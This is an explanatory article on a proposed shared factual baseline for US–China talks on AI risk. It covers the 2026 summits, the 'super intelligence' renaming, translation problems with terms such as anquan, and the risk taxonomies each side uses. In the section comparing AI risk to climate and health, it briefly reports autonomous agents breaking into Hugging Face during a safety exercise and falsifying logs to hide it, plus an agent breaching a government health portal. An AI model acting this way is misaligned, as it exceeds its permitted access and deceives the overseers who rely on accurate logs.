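# Shared metrics as a common factual baseline for international discussion of AI risk

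## What a common factual baseline is and why it is proposed for AI risk

A common factual baseline is a set of terms, measurements and findings that all parties to a discussion accept as a starting point, whatever policies they favor. Governments have worked from such baselines for decades in climate policy, where they count emissions in the same units, and in public health, where they report outbreaks under the same rules. Researchers in China and the United States now propose one for the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them.

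The clearest recent version comes from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. On 28 September 2026, three days after the American and Chinese presidents ended a summit in Washington, Liu published an article on where their governments' new talks about AI should begin. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese account of the South China Morning Post's report, Liu argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe, so the two countries should track how the risks change and adjust their level of response to match. To do that, officials, companies and researchers on both sides need terms they all understand the same way. Liu said those terms should settle how much autonomy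 makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

Liu proposed that each country keep its own AI plans and core technology, and that countries share only a minimum that would keep working even if competition got worse. The article was not neutral, though. Liu complained that most advanced American models are closed, which makes their risks hard for outsiders to judge, and called on American companies to publish more. CICIR also objected to a few leading companies in effect deciding the direction of AI governance, according to 최, Beijing correspondent of the Korean agency Newspim. Chinese developers already release most of their models openly, so a disclosure norm would probably be less of a burden for them.

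Americans have asked for something similar. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the talks establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed that the two countries aim for a common understanding of a short list of risks and the techniques for reducing them. They explicitly did not want a treaty, or even shared norms.

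### Terms, metrics, indicators, thresholds and assessments

"Shared facts" can mean several things, and the example of a sick child shows how they differ. A *term* is a word with a settled meaning, such as "fever" for a body temperature above the normal range. A *metric* is a defined procedure that turns observations into a number, such as taking a temperature with a thermometer under the tongue. An *indicator* is a metric that people use as a sign of something they cannot measure directly, as when parents read 38.5°C and worry about infection. A *threshold* is a value or condition at which an agreed action becomes due, such as the 38°C above which a school sends children home. An *assessment* is a judgement that weighs all the evidence and includes a level of confidence, as when a doctor considers the reading, the child's throat and what is going round the class, and decides that the illness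 is probably flu.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The parents learn little from an accurate thermometer if the infection causes no fever. The school in the next town may send children home at 37.5°C, and neither school has made a mistake about temperature.

The items on Liu's list therefore differ in kind. "Dangerous autonomy" is a term, but two governments that both fear it may have different AI models in mind until they also have a metric. Any such metric will be an indicator, because nobody can measure danger in a model directly. "Security incident" is also a term, and it becomes a threshold once a duty to report depends on it. The question of when to slow or stop training requires a threshold, and it goes well beyond vocabulary because any answer must include what somebody has to do when the threshold is reached.

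### Agreeing on words, on numbers and on what to do

Two governments can adopt the same words and mean different things by them. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, both sides spoke of "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, compared the two official accounts and concluded that Washington was advertising deals while Beijing was advertising a doctrine. Agreement on numbers goes further because either side can repeat the procedure behind them, but it does not settle policy. Two countries may accept the same figure for global emissions and still argue for years over who should cut them.

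Countries can agree on what to do before they agree on definitions or metrics. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed, without relying on any metric, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This was an easy case, however, because each side already wanted the outcome. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has since called for detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling the risk that the statement addresses, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

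Coordination is narrower than agreement. Parties coordinate when they choose compatible actions because each expects the others to do the same, as when drivers keep to one side of the road. They need not like each other or want the same things. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend an even looser approach, "parallel" action, which they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country tests its models and reduces risks for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. They contrast this with the position of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

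Neither approach depends on shared values, but conditional action depends on the baseline much more than parallel action does. If the two countries act in parallel, mismatched definitions only mean that each learns less from the other's reports. If one country slows training only because the other does, it has to be able to tell whether the other has really slowed. The definitions then become the terms of a bargain, and each government has a reason to draft them to suit its own companies.

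Neutral terminology means words that a party can use without conceding a political or moral point. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods but, as aisafetychina reports, says that China would not let itself be brought into frameworks that the United States alone defines. On Cai's argument, a technically sound definition may still not be neutral if only one side wrote it. Another Chinese specialist, Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, warns in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* against turning technical and safety standards into weapons or markers of bloc membership.

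### Why AI risk, and why the climate and health comparisons

The most concrete reason for a shared vocabulary is that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system issues a false warning or carries out a cyber operation that nobody intended. The other government, with little time and even less trust, might then retaliate against a malfunction. Events in 2026 made this easier to picture. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials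 in Beijing would have wanted to know very quickly whether the breach was an accident or an attack.

Informed people also disagree widely about the technology itself, which is another reason for proposing a common baseline. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* lists this disagreement among the differences from nuclear arms control. Some expect a "normal" technology that takes decades to spread, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. In addition, private companies rather than governments drive American development, so competing firms hold much of the evidence that diplomats would need.

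*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) takes the contrast with nuclear weapons further. A handful of states keep nuclear arsenals in known places and control them through chains of command, while AI models spread across borders. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang argues that a hotline between two capitals suits a missile crisis, but that AI needs something closer to the early-warning systems of public health. The article is an opinion piece, and its analogy has limits but explains why people who want a baseline for AI often look at climate and health institutions.

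Four of those institutions matter most for the comparison. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published climate research for governments and does no research of its own. Governments approve its summaries. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI that can be compared to the IPCC. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 1992 treaty under which countries report their emissions and negotiate over them. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, collects health statistics from its member states and coordinates the response to epidemics. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report health emergencies to the WHO.

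### The American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China agreed in 2023 to hold official talks on AI and met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The two governments then held no official session for two years.

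Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 restarted the process. The two presidents agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that this responded to concern on both sides that terrorists and criminal gangs could misuse AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from such groups. The Chinese announcement did not specify the scope of the talks.

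The second summit, in Washington, produced more structure. Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet setting out a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The fact sheet used Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", which Beijing did not adopt, and left unclear which incidents would call for a message. Yang described the channel as, for now, an open line between Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body to support it. It is also slightly unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it to be running already, but in a speech on 10 November Bessent spoke of a channel that the two sides had agreed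 to establish.

In that speech, to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the item closest to shared measurement. He also said that nobody should harbour illusions about the differences between the two countries.

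Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) presents this remark alongside a short Chinese record of the meeting, which adds little detail. Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

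No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, as VOA noted the following week. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as reporting only that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The lack of a written text matters because Bessent's sentence refers to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions," which differ in scope. Only the first would cover an AI system that picks a supply route. Until the understanding is written down, each government can follow the narrow reading while holding the other to the broad one.

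It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. In their reports on the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times, VOA and Rediff describe what the leaders and Bessent said but mention no separate session of officials or experts. The outcomes announced between May and November include no agreed definition of an incident and no agreed numbers.

### Can a technical vocabulary survive the rivalry?

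One reason for hope is that unofficial talks between China and the United States have continued through a steep decline in official relations. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms (肖, 孙 and colleagues, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, 2026). McGlynn and Ding (2025) analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages and found considerable overlap in the risks that writers on each side perceive. Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre, concludes that the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse are political rather than technical.

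This evidence is only partly encouraging. The scholars in the unofficial talks can agree on a definition without binding a ministry or a company to it, and overlap between documents shows that people worry about similar things but doesn't show that they measure them the same way. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University made the more modest case to VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks is the "low-hanging fruit". Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could be something to build on.

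McGuire is more doubtful, and told a panel covered by VOA that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate. In McGuire's view, the United States leads in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to treat a safety proposal as a move in the race. Recent US and Chinese policy gives this view some support. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington tightened its rules on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao lists further moves from the summer, including Bessent's talk of sanctions on Chinese AI companies and a Chinese government database's report of a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese technology company Alibaba barred its staff from using the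 model.

Still, McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, and the optimists do not expect the rivalry to end. They disagree about how much cooperation is politically possible, and the record up to November fits either view. The governments kept talking while the chip controls tightened, and they put very little in writing. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

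## Agreeing on names and definitions across languages

Agreeing on a shared term usually takes four steps. Each side lists how its officials use the word, drafters write a definition from the two lists, translators check that it means the same in both languages, and the group drops or leaves vague whatever it still cannot agree on. Every step can go wrong. Officials in one country may use the word in several ways, drafters may favor their own side in the definition, the other language may have no matching word, and the terms the group drops are often the ones it most needed to settle.

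### Glossaries written by rivals

Participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks found early on that they lacked shared definitions and so could not understand each other's views precisely, according to Colin Kahl, who led the American team (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025). They formed a terminology group and published a glossary in August 2024.

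In Munich in February 2024, the teams started with six entries: lethality, unmanned systems, weapons systems in general, autonomous weapons, the pair "autonomy and automation", and how people and machines interact. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they chose to compare the definitions each government's agencies had already published rather than draft ones that both sides could accept.

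The comparison is useful because official definitions can differ widely. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China reserved the term for weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but can be recalled therefore meets the US definition but not the Chinese one. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons", the ban as China defines the term would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build.

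Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the terminology group in 2023, told the Brookings audience that its members had also tried to map why the two sides understood "meaningful human control" differently. The teams also worked through scenarios written by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who described accidents with AI-enabled weapons without revealing whose weapons they were. This let participants discuss the danger without having to defend a country.

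Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, credited the glossary with leading to the statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The dates make that doubtful. The statement came three months after the glossary, but Brookings had reported in the spring of 2024, while the glossary was still being prepared, that the experts agreed on the nuclear principle.

The Tsinghua team took encouragement from an older glossary. In 2015, the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published the first edition of their *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*, with China leading the work. The glossary has more than 200 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian, most of them technical or taken from treaties. It left out "strategic stability", which Washington and Beijing still interpreted differently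 in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who dates the glossary to 2022, said it took ten years of difficult discussions. Its clearest later use has been as a precedent. Xiao said that if five nuclear powers could agree on such sensitive terms, two countries could try the same for AI.

American and Russian experts faced a harder problem with cyber terms. Russian officials speak of "information security", which includes the content of messages, while American officials speak of "cybersecurity", which concerns networks and data. To an American, the Russian term sounds like a justification for censorship. In 2011 the EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, and Moscow State University's Information Security Institute published 20 agreed definitions, including one for "cyber war". A 2014 edition brought the total to 40. The experts reached agreement by treating cyberspace as one part of a wider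 information space and defining only that part, which left the disagreement about content unresolved.

When the two governments agreed on a communication channel for cyber incidents in June 2013, they avoided both words and used "information and communications technologies" instead. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. That operation combined hacking with propaganda, so it fell on both sides of the experts' distinction.

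### Two names for one dialogue

The American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 are almost the same except in what they call the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The texts also differ slightly on timing, with the American one putting the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".

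Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would stop using the word "artificial". After dinner with Xi two days later, he wrote that the Chinese president "seemed to like" the new name. The White House went further and said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi's interpreters kept using "artificial intelligence", according to a story in the Greek outlet Reporter.gr that cites the Associated Press.

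Beijing had to respond to Trump's term "super intelligence" without contradicting him or adopting it. On 26 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side" and respects its choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could "seek consensus". The reply was skilful because respecting the U.S. term did not commit China to using it. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that the ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of the conversation.

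The reply then changed as it passed through other languages. Xinhua's Russian service translated Trump's two words as a single one, *sverkhintellekt*, the Russian for "superintelligence". The Chinese newspaper Global Times also wrote "superintelligence" in English. The Japanese edition of People's Daily transliterated the English phrase instead of translating it. The Romanian broadcaster ProTV made the biggest change. The Știrile ProTV article *China „respectă” decizia SUA de a redenumi inteligența artificială* changed "attaches importance to" to "takes into consideration", then reported that China was considering adopting Trump's term, which the ministry had not said.

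The one-word spelling matters because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. No such machine has been shown to exist. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* raised the question of how to read a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which might now concern ChatGPT or a hypothetical system far beyond any human. Chinese readers would face the same confusion. Easy Mandarin News' *Trump Talks About AI* (2026), on a site for language learners, translates Trump's phrase as *chaoji zhineng*, a term that Chinese researchers use for the hypothetical system. In February the state-run newspaper China Daily had published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview about whether to slow the development of superintelligence,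 meaning a future technology that some scientists want to prohibit.

For now, the American term "super intelligence" is only a synonym for "artificial intelligence". On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to use the new term instead of the old one. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new name covers exactly the systems that the old legal definition covered. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so the new term also applies to spam filters.

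The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. The definition could be a bigger problem than the name. If Congress narrows "SI" to the most capable systems, the American channel for "SI incidents" will cover less, while the Chinese channel for "AI incidents" will cover as much as before. American legislators could thus change what the arrangement means without China agreeing to the change or necessarily noticing it.

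The name is also hard for anyone else to adopt without taking a side. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and in the same UN speech he opposed international restrictions on it. According to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order adds that frontier systems "amplify human ingenuity" and that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old term. A diplomat who says "super intelligence" repeats a claim about how impressive the technology is.

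Still, the two names have done little visible harm. Rediff reported that after the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent spoke of military decisions that "SI makes" and Xinhua of risks associated with "AI". Both sides plainly meant the same technology, and officials can run a meeting under two names as long as each side knows what the other means. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, seemed more worried about substance, warning that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

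### *Anquan*, *baofa* and general intelligence

Some differences in terminology come from the languages themselves. English separates "safety", which usually concerns accidents and general harm, from "security", which implies an attacker. An airline, for example, has a safety department for engine failures and a security department for hijackers. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains.

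Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they choose differently. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), a Stanford translation of a Chinese document, uses "security". The *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, uses "safety" in its English title and "security" in its first principle. The Chinese word is probably the same in both places, though an English reader may look for a reason behind the switch.

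The ambiguity of *anquan* can make two positions look closer than they are. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which appears in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers about safeguards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this reading, citing a technical standard that Chinese regulators issued three months later, also in the name of *anquan*. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standard.

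China Media Project is right that *anquan* covers political control as well as accidents, and that a Western reader of the pledge could miss this. However, the standard concerns chatbots offered to the Chinese public, and a company that censors its chatbot can also worry about losing control of a model. Singer's consensus may be real for loss of control. The use of *anquan* doesn't show whether it is, so negotiators would have to name the particular danger they mean.

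A newer problem concerns the Chinese term *zhineng baofa* and the English phrase "intelligence explosion". The British mathematician Jack Good coined the English phrase in 1965 to describe a machine's runaway cycle of improving itself, according to the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in a *zhineng baofa* AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

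Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Baofa* is the ordinary word for an epidemic breaking out or a volcano erupting, and people also use it for any sudden surge. Chinese has a more literal word for an explosion, *baozha*, which writers often use when they translate Good. Depending on the reading, *Qiushi* was discussing either machines that redesign themselves or very fast progress. The warning about human survival is grave either way, but a policy for self-redesigning machines would include monitoring for AI systems doing AI research, while a policy for fast progress might not.

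A term's meaning can also change over time. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that readers could safely assume the first meaning when Beijing used the term in 2017, but not in 2026, when the new Five-Year Plan listed it separately from general-purpose large models. American translators still chose "general purpose" in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview in which a leading Chinese AI scientist describes the race to build AGI as a struggle to control the narrative.

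At the 2025 Brookings event, Dong Ting gave two explanations for Chinese caution about AGI. One was a philosophical tradition that treats knowledge as endless accumulation from experience. The other was simply that many Chinese companies were concentrating on practical applications. The second explanation fits later developments better, because some Chinese laboratory leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself, and their philosophical tradition presumably did not change in 22 months.

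### Dropping "safety" from a name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy feared that the change would narrow the institute's attention to deliberate attacks. In Chinese, *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", so a translation could use the same word for both names and hide the change. The United States also dropped "safety" in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

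By December 2025, the two best-known members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies founded in 2024, had stopped calling themselves safety institutes. That month the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they said better described their technical work. Politics probably mattered too, since the Trump administration disliked the word "safety", although the members did not give this as a reason.

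The new name describes what the members do but not why they do it. A government that wants to slow AI down and one that wants to sell more of it can both belong to a network for measurement. This may be the most practical route to neutral terminology, but "measurement" doesn't indicate which measurements matter, as "safety" did. China does not belong to the network, so the new name hasn't been shown to bring rivals together.

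### What WHO naming rules can and cannot do

The WHO has gone further than any AI body in writing rules for neutral names. In 2015 it asked scientists not to name new diseases after places, people, animals or occupations, and to avoid words that cause undue fear. It was clearly targeting names such as "Middle East respiratory syndrome".

During the COVID-19 pandemic, journalists and politicians spoke of the "UK variant" and the "Indian variant". Scientists had neutral labels, such as B.1.1.7, but hardly anyone else could remember them. In May 2021 the WHO gave the main variants Greek letters, so these two became Alpha and Delta, while scientists kept the technical labels for research. Officials argued that no country should suffer stigma for detecting and reporting a variant. Naming therefore also affects data collection, because a government that expects a disease to be named after its country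 has a reason to look less hard for it.

In November 2021 the WHO skipped the Greek letters Nu and Xi and named a new coronavirus variant Omicron. It said that "Nu" sounded too much like "new" and that "Xi" was a common surname. Critics suspected that it was sparing the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The WHO's explanation does follow from the 2015 rules for naming diseases, which tell scientists to avoid names that offend national or ethnic groups, but someone still had to judge which names would offend, and the critics did not trust the WHO to do that.

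In 2022 the WHO replaced "monkeypox" with "mpox" after reports of racist language during that year's outbreak. It allowed both names for a year so that doctors could adjust and databases could be updated. The old name was misleading as well as offensive. Scientists first identified the virus in laboratory monkeys in 1958, but its natural hosts are more likely to be rodents.

The evidence that neutral names reduce stigma is weaker than the policy suggests. Yulin Hswen and colleagues (2021) examined hashtags on Twitter in March 2020, around when Trump first tweeted "Chinese virus". About half of the hashtags that appeared with "#chinesevirus" expressed anti-Asian sentiment, compared with a fifth of those that appeared with "#covid19". This correlation does not show that the name caused the hostility, because people who already disliked China were more likely to pick that hashtag.

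An experiment can separate the two, since the researcher chooses the name. Theodore Masters-Waage, Nilotpal Jha and Jochen Reb (2020) ran two studies in three countries, with about 900 participants in total, and varied whether people read about "COVID-19", "coronavirus", "Wuhan virus" or "China virus". They found no evidence that the place names made people more hostile to the Chinese. A single reading is much less exposure than months of headlines, so the result does not rule out a slower effect. Few comparable experiments have tested "Delta" or "mpox".

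South African scientists reported the Omicron variant promptly and the WHO gave it a neutral name, but governments around the world still banned flights from southern Africa within days. The name kept the variant from being labelled South African, but the country was still penalized for being first to report it. A country that disclosed an AI accident would have similar worries, and a neutral term for the accident would address only a small part of them.

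### The same probability word in different countries

Readers can understand a word differently even after a group has agreed on a definition and published it. The IPCC has had this problem with words for probability. Its authors use a fixed scale, printed in its reports, on which "likely" means a chance above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) reports a study of how 10,792 people in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, understood the IPCC's probability words. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, as the IPCC prints them, while others saw the numerical range beside the word every time.

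Participants in nearly every country took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Including the numbers in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official scale and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was very similar across languages, which suggests that using words for probabilities causes more of the misunderstanding than bad translation does.

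Translation may make misreadings of probability phrases worse. In *Lost in translation?* (2013), Adam Harris and colleagues compared readers in China and the United Kingdom and found that both groups' interpretations differed from the IPCC's intended meanings, the Chinese readers' by more. A British and a Chinese official could therefore read faithful translations of the same approved sentence and come away with different ideas of the risk.

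These participants were members of the public, and officials with a scientific adviser would presumably do better. But adding a number is easy enough to be worth doing anyway. A joint statement that a model is "unlikely" to help an amateur make a weapon should give a numerical probability next to the word. Without one, the two governments will not find out that they disagree until only one of them is alarmed.

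### When vagueness helps

Not every term needs a precise shared meaning. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied how a natural history museum in Berkeley, California, worked between 1907 and 1939. Its director wanted evidence about evolution, its patron wanted to preserve a record of a vanishing wilderness, and the trappers who supplied many of the animals wanted to be paid. These people never agreed on what the museum was for. They cooperated through what Star and Griesemer called *boundary objects*, which different groups can use for different purposes while still recognising them as the same objects.

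An animal skin was one such object, which the trapper treated as merchandise and the director treated as data. The arrangement worked because the museum required collectors to record where and when they had caught each animal on standard forms. A skin without that information was of little scientific use. People can therefore use a boundary object for different purposes, but the facts they all rely on must be recorded precisely. People who invoke the idea to defend vague language tend to overlook this requirement.

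Diplomats use vagueness more deliberately. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed in China without permission. China demanded an apology, but the United States refused because it did not accept blame. The American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing, and Chinese officials translated the phrase with words that their public could take as an apology. Each government understood what the other was doing, and China released the 24 crew members.

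The ambiguity worked because the letter had to settle only one incident, and nobody had to apply "very sorry" to a later collision. Ambiguous wording about Taiwan has stayed in use for longer and caused more trouble. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué between the United States and China, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises". The difference helped the two countries open embassies, but they still argue about what Washington accepted, and each arms sale to Taiwan revives the argument.

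A vague term is fairly safe when it serves to bring people together for talks, as the name of the American and Chinese dialogue does. It becomes dangerous when officials have to apply it repeatedly, quickly and separately. "Incident" is such a term, because an official in one capital must decide whether an event requires a message to the other.

The most specific proposal so far would not solve this. Stan reports that before the September summit the Americans suggested an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese term for national security, *guojia anquan*, officially includes the political security of the Party's rule. China Media Project found that sample questions sold to Chinese developers treated negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Washington might therefore expect an alert about a runaway hacking agent, while Beijing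 might expect one about an American chatbot that spreads criticism of the Party. Even with a perfect translation, neither government would learn of the difference until the first alert arrived. Negotiators would find it sooner if each side separately marked which of ten invented cases it would report.

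## Which harms the shared categories include

A list of risks determines what officials will measure. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on six greenhouse gases, and countries built their national inventories around those six. The list left out nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories use to make computer chips and flat screens. The treaty did not require countries to count it until negotiators added it for the period from 2013. Many governments therefore had no figures for it before then, although scientists knew that it warmed the planet.

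If a shared list of AI risks has a heading for fraud but none for political subversion, governments will count frauds, compare trends and pay for research on fraud. A government that worries most about subversion will see little point in taking part.

### Four lists of AI risks

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by independent experts with advice from a government-nominated panel, sorts risks into three groups. China's main list is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation that grew out of a Chinese government conference, published another list in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary framework for companies in 2023.

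| List | Sorts by | Main groups | Where AI help with a bioweapon belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Source and impact | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Malicious use |
| TC260 | Where the risk arises | Endogenous (inside the technology); application (in its use); derivative (wider effects, such as on jobs) | Application, in the 2024 edition |
| World Internet Conference | Kind of impact | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential | Misuse or catastrophic |
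| NIST | Steps in managing risk | Govern; map; measure; manage | A separate item in the 2024 supplement |

NIST's framework differs from the others because it describes how a company can look for risks but mostly leaves the company to decide which ones matter. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI does list 12 risks, including false answers and assistance with chemical and biological weapons, but it has no separate item for loss of control.

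The lists put the same danger in different categories, though they do not contradict one another. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies loss of control as a malfunction. The World Internet Conference puts it among catastrophic risks, and the 2024 edition of the Chinese framework put it under ethics. If two governments exchanged figures for "malfunctions", one might include escaped agents and the other might not.

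The report from the World Internet Conference is meant to help with this. Its leaders included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Its contributors came from organizations including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution, but no American AI developer took part. The report calls for a way to map risks across frameworks, but it compares the main frameworks in a single paragraph and does not match their items one by one.

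It is more useful for setting priorities because it rated the evidence for each of its five areas separately from severity. The evidence of cyberattacks and fraud was strong. It found little real-world exposure to catastrophic risks, but rated their possible consequences as severe. It then ranked situations by urgency and by potential consequences, without numerical cut-offs. Rating evidence and severity separately matters because incident counts favour harms that happen often and in public, and omit catastrophes that have never happened, however bad they might be. Media-based records from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, but the World Internet Conference warns that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents.

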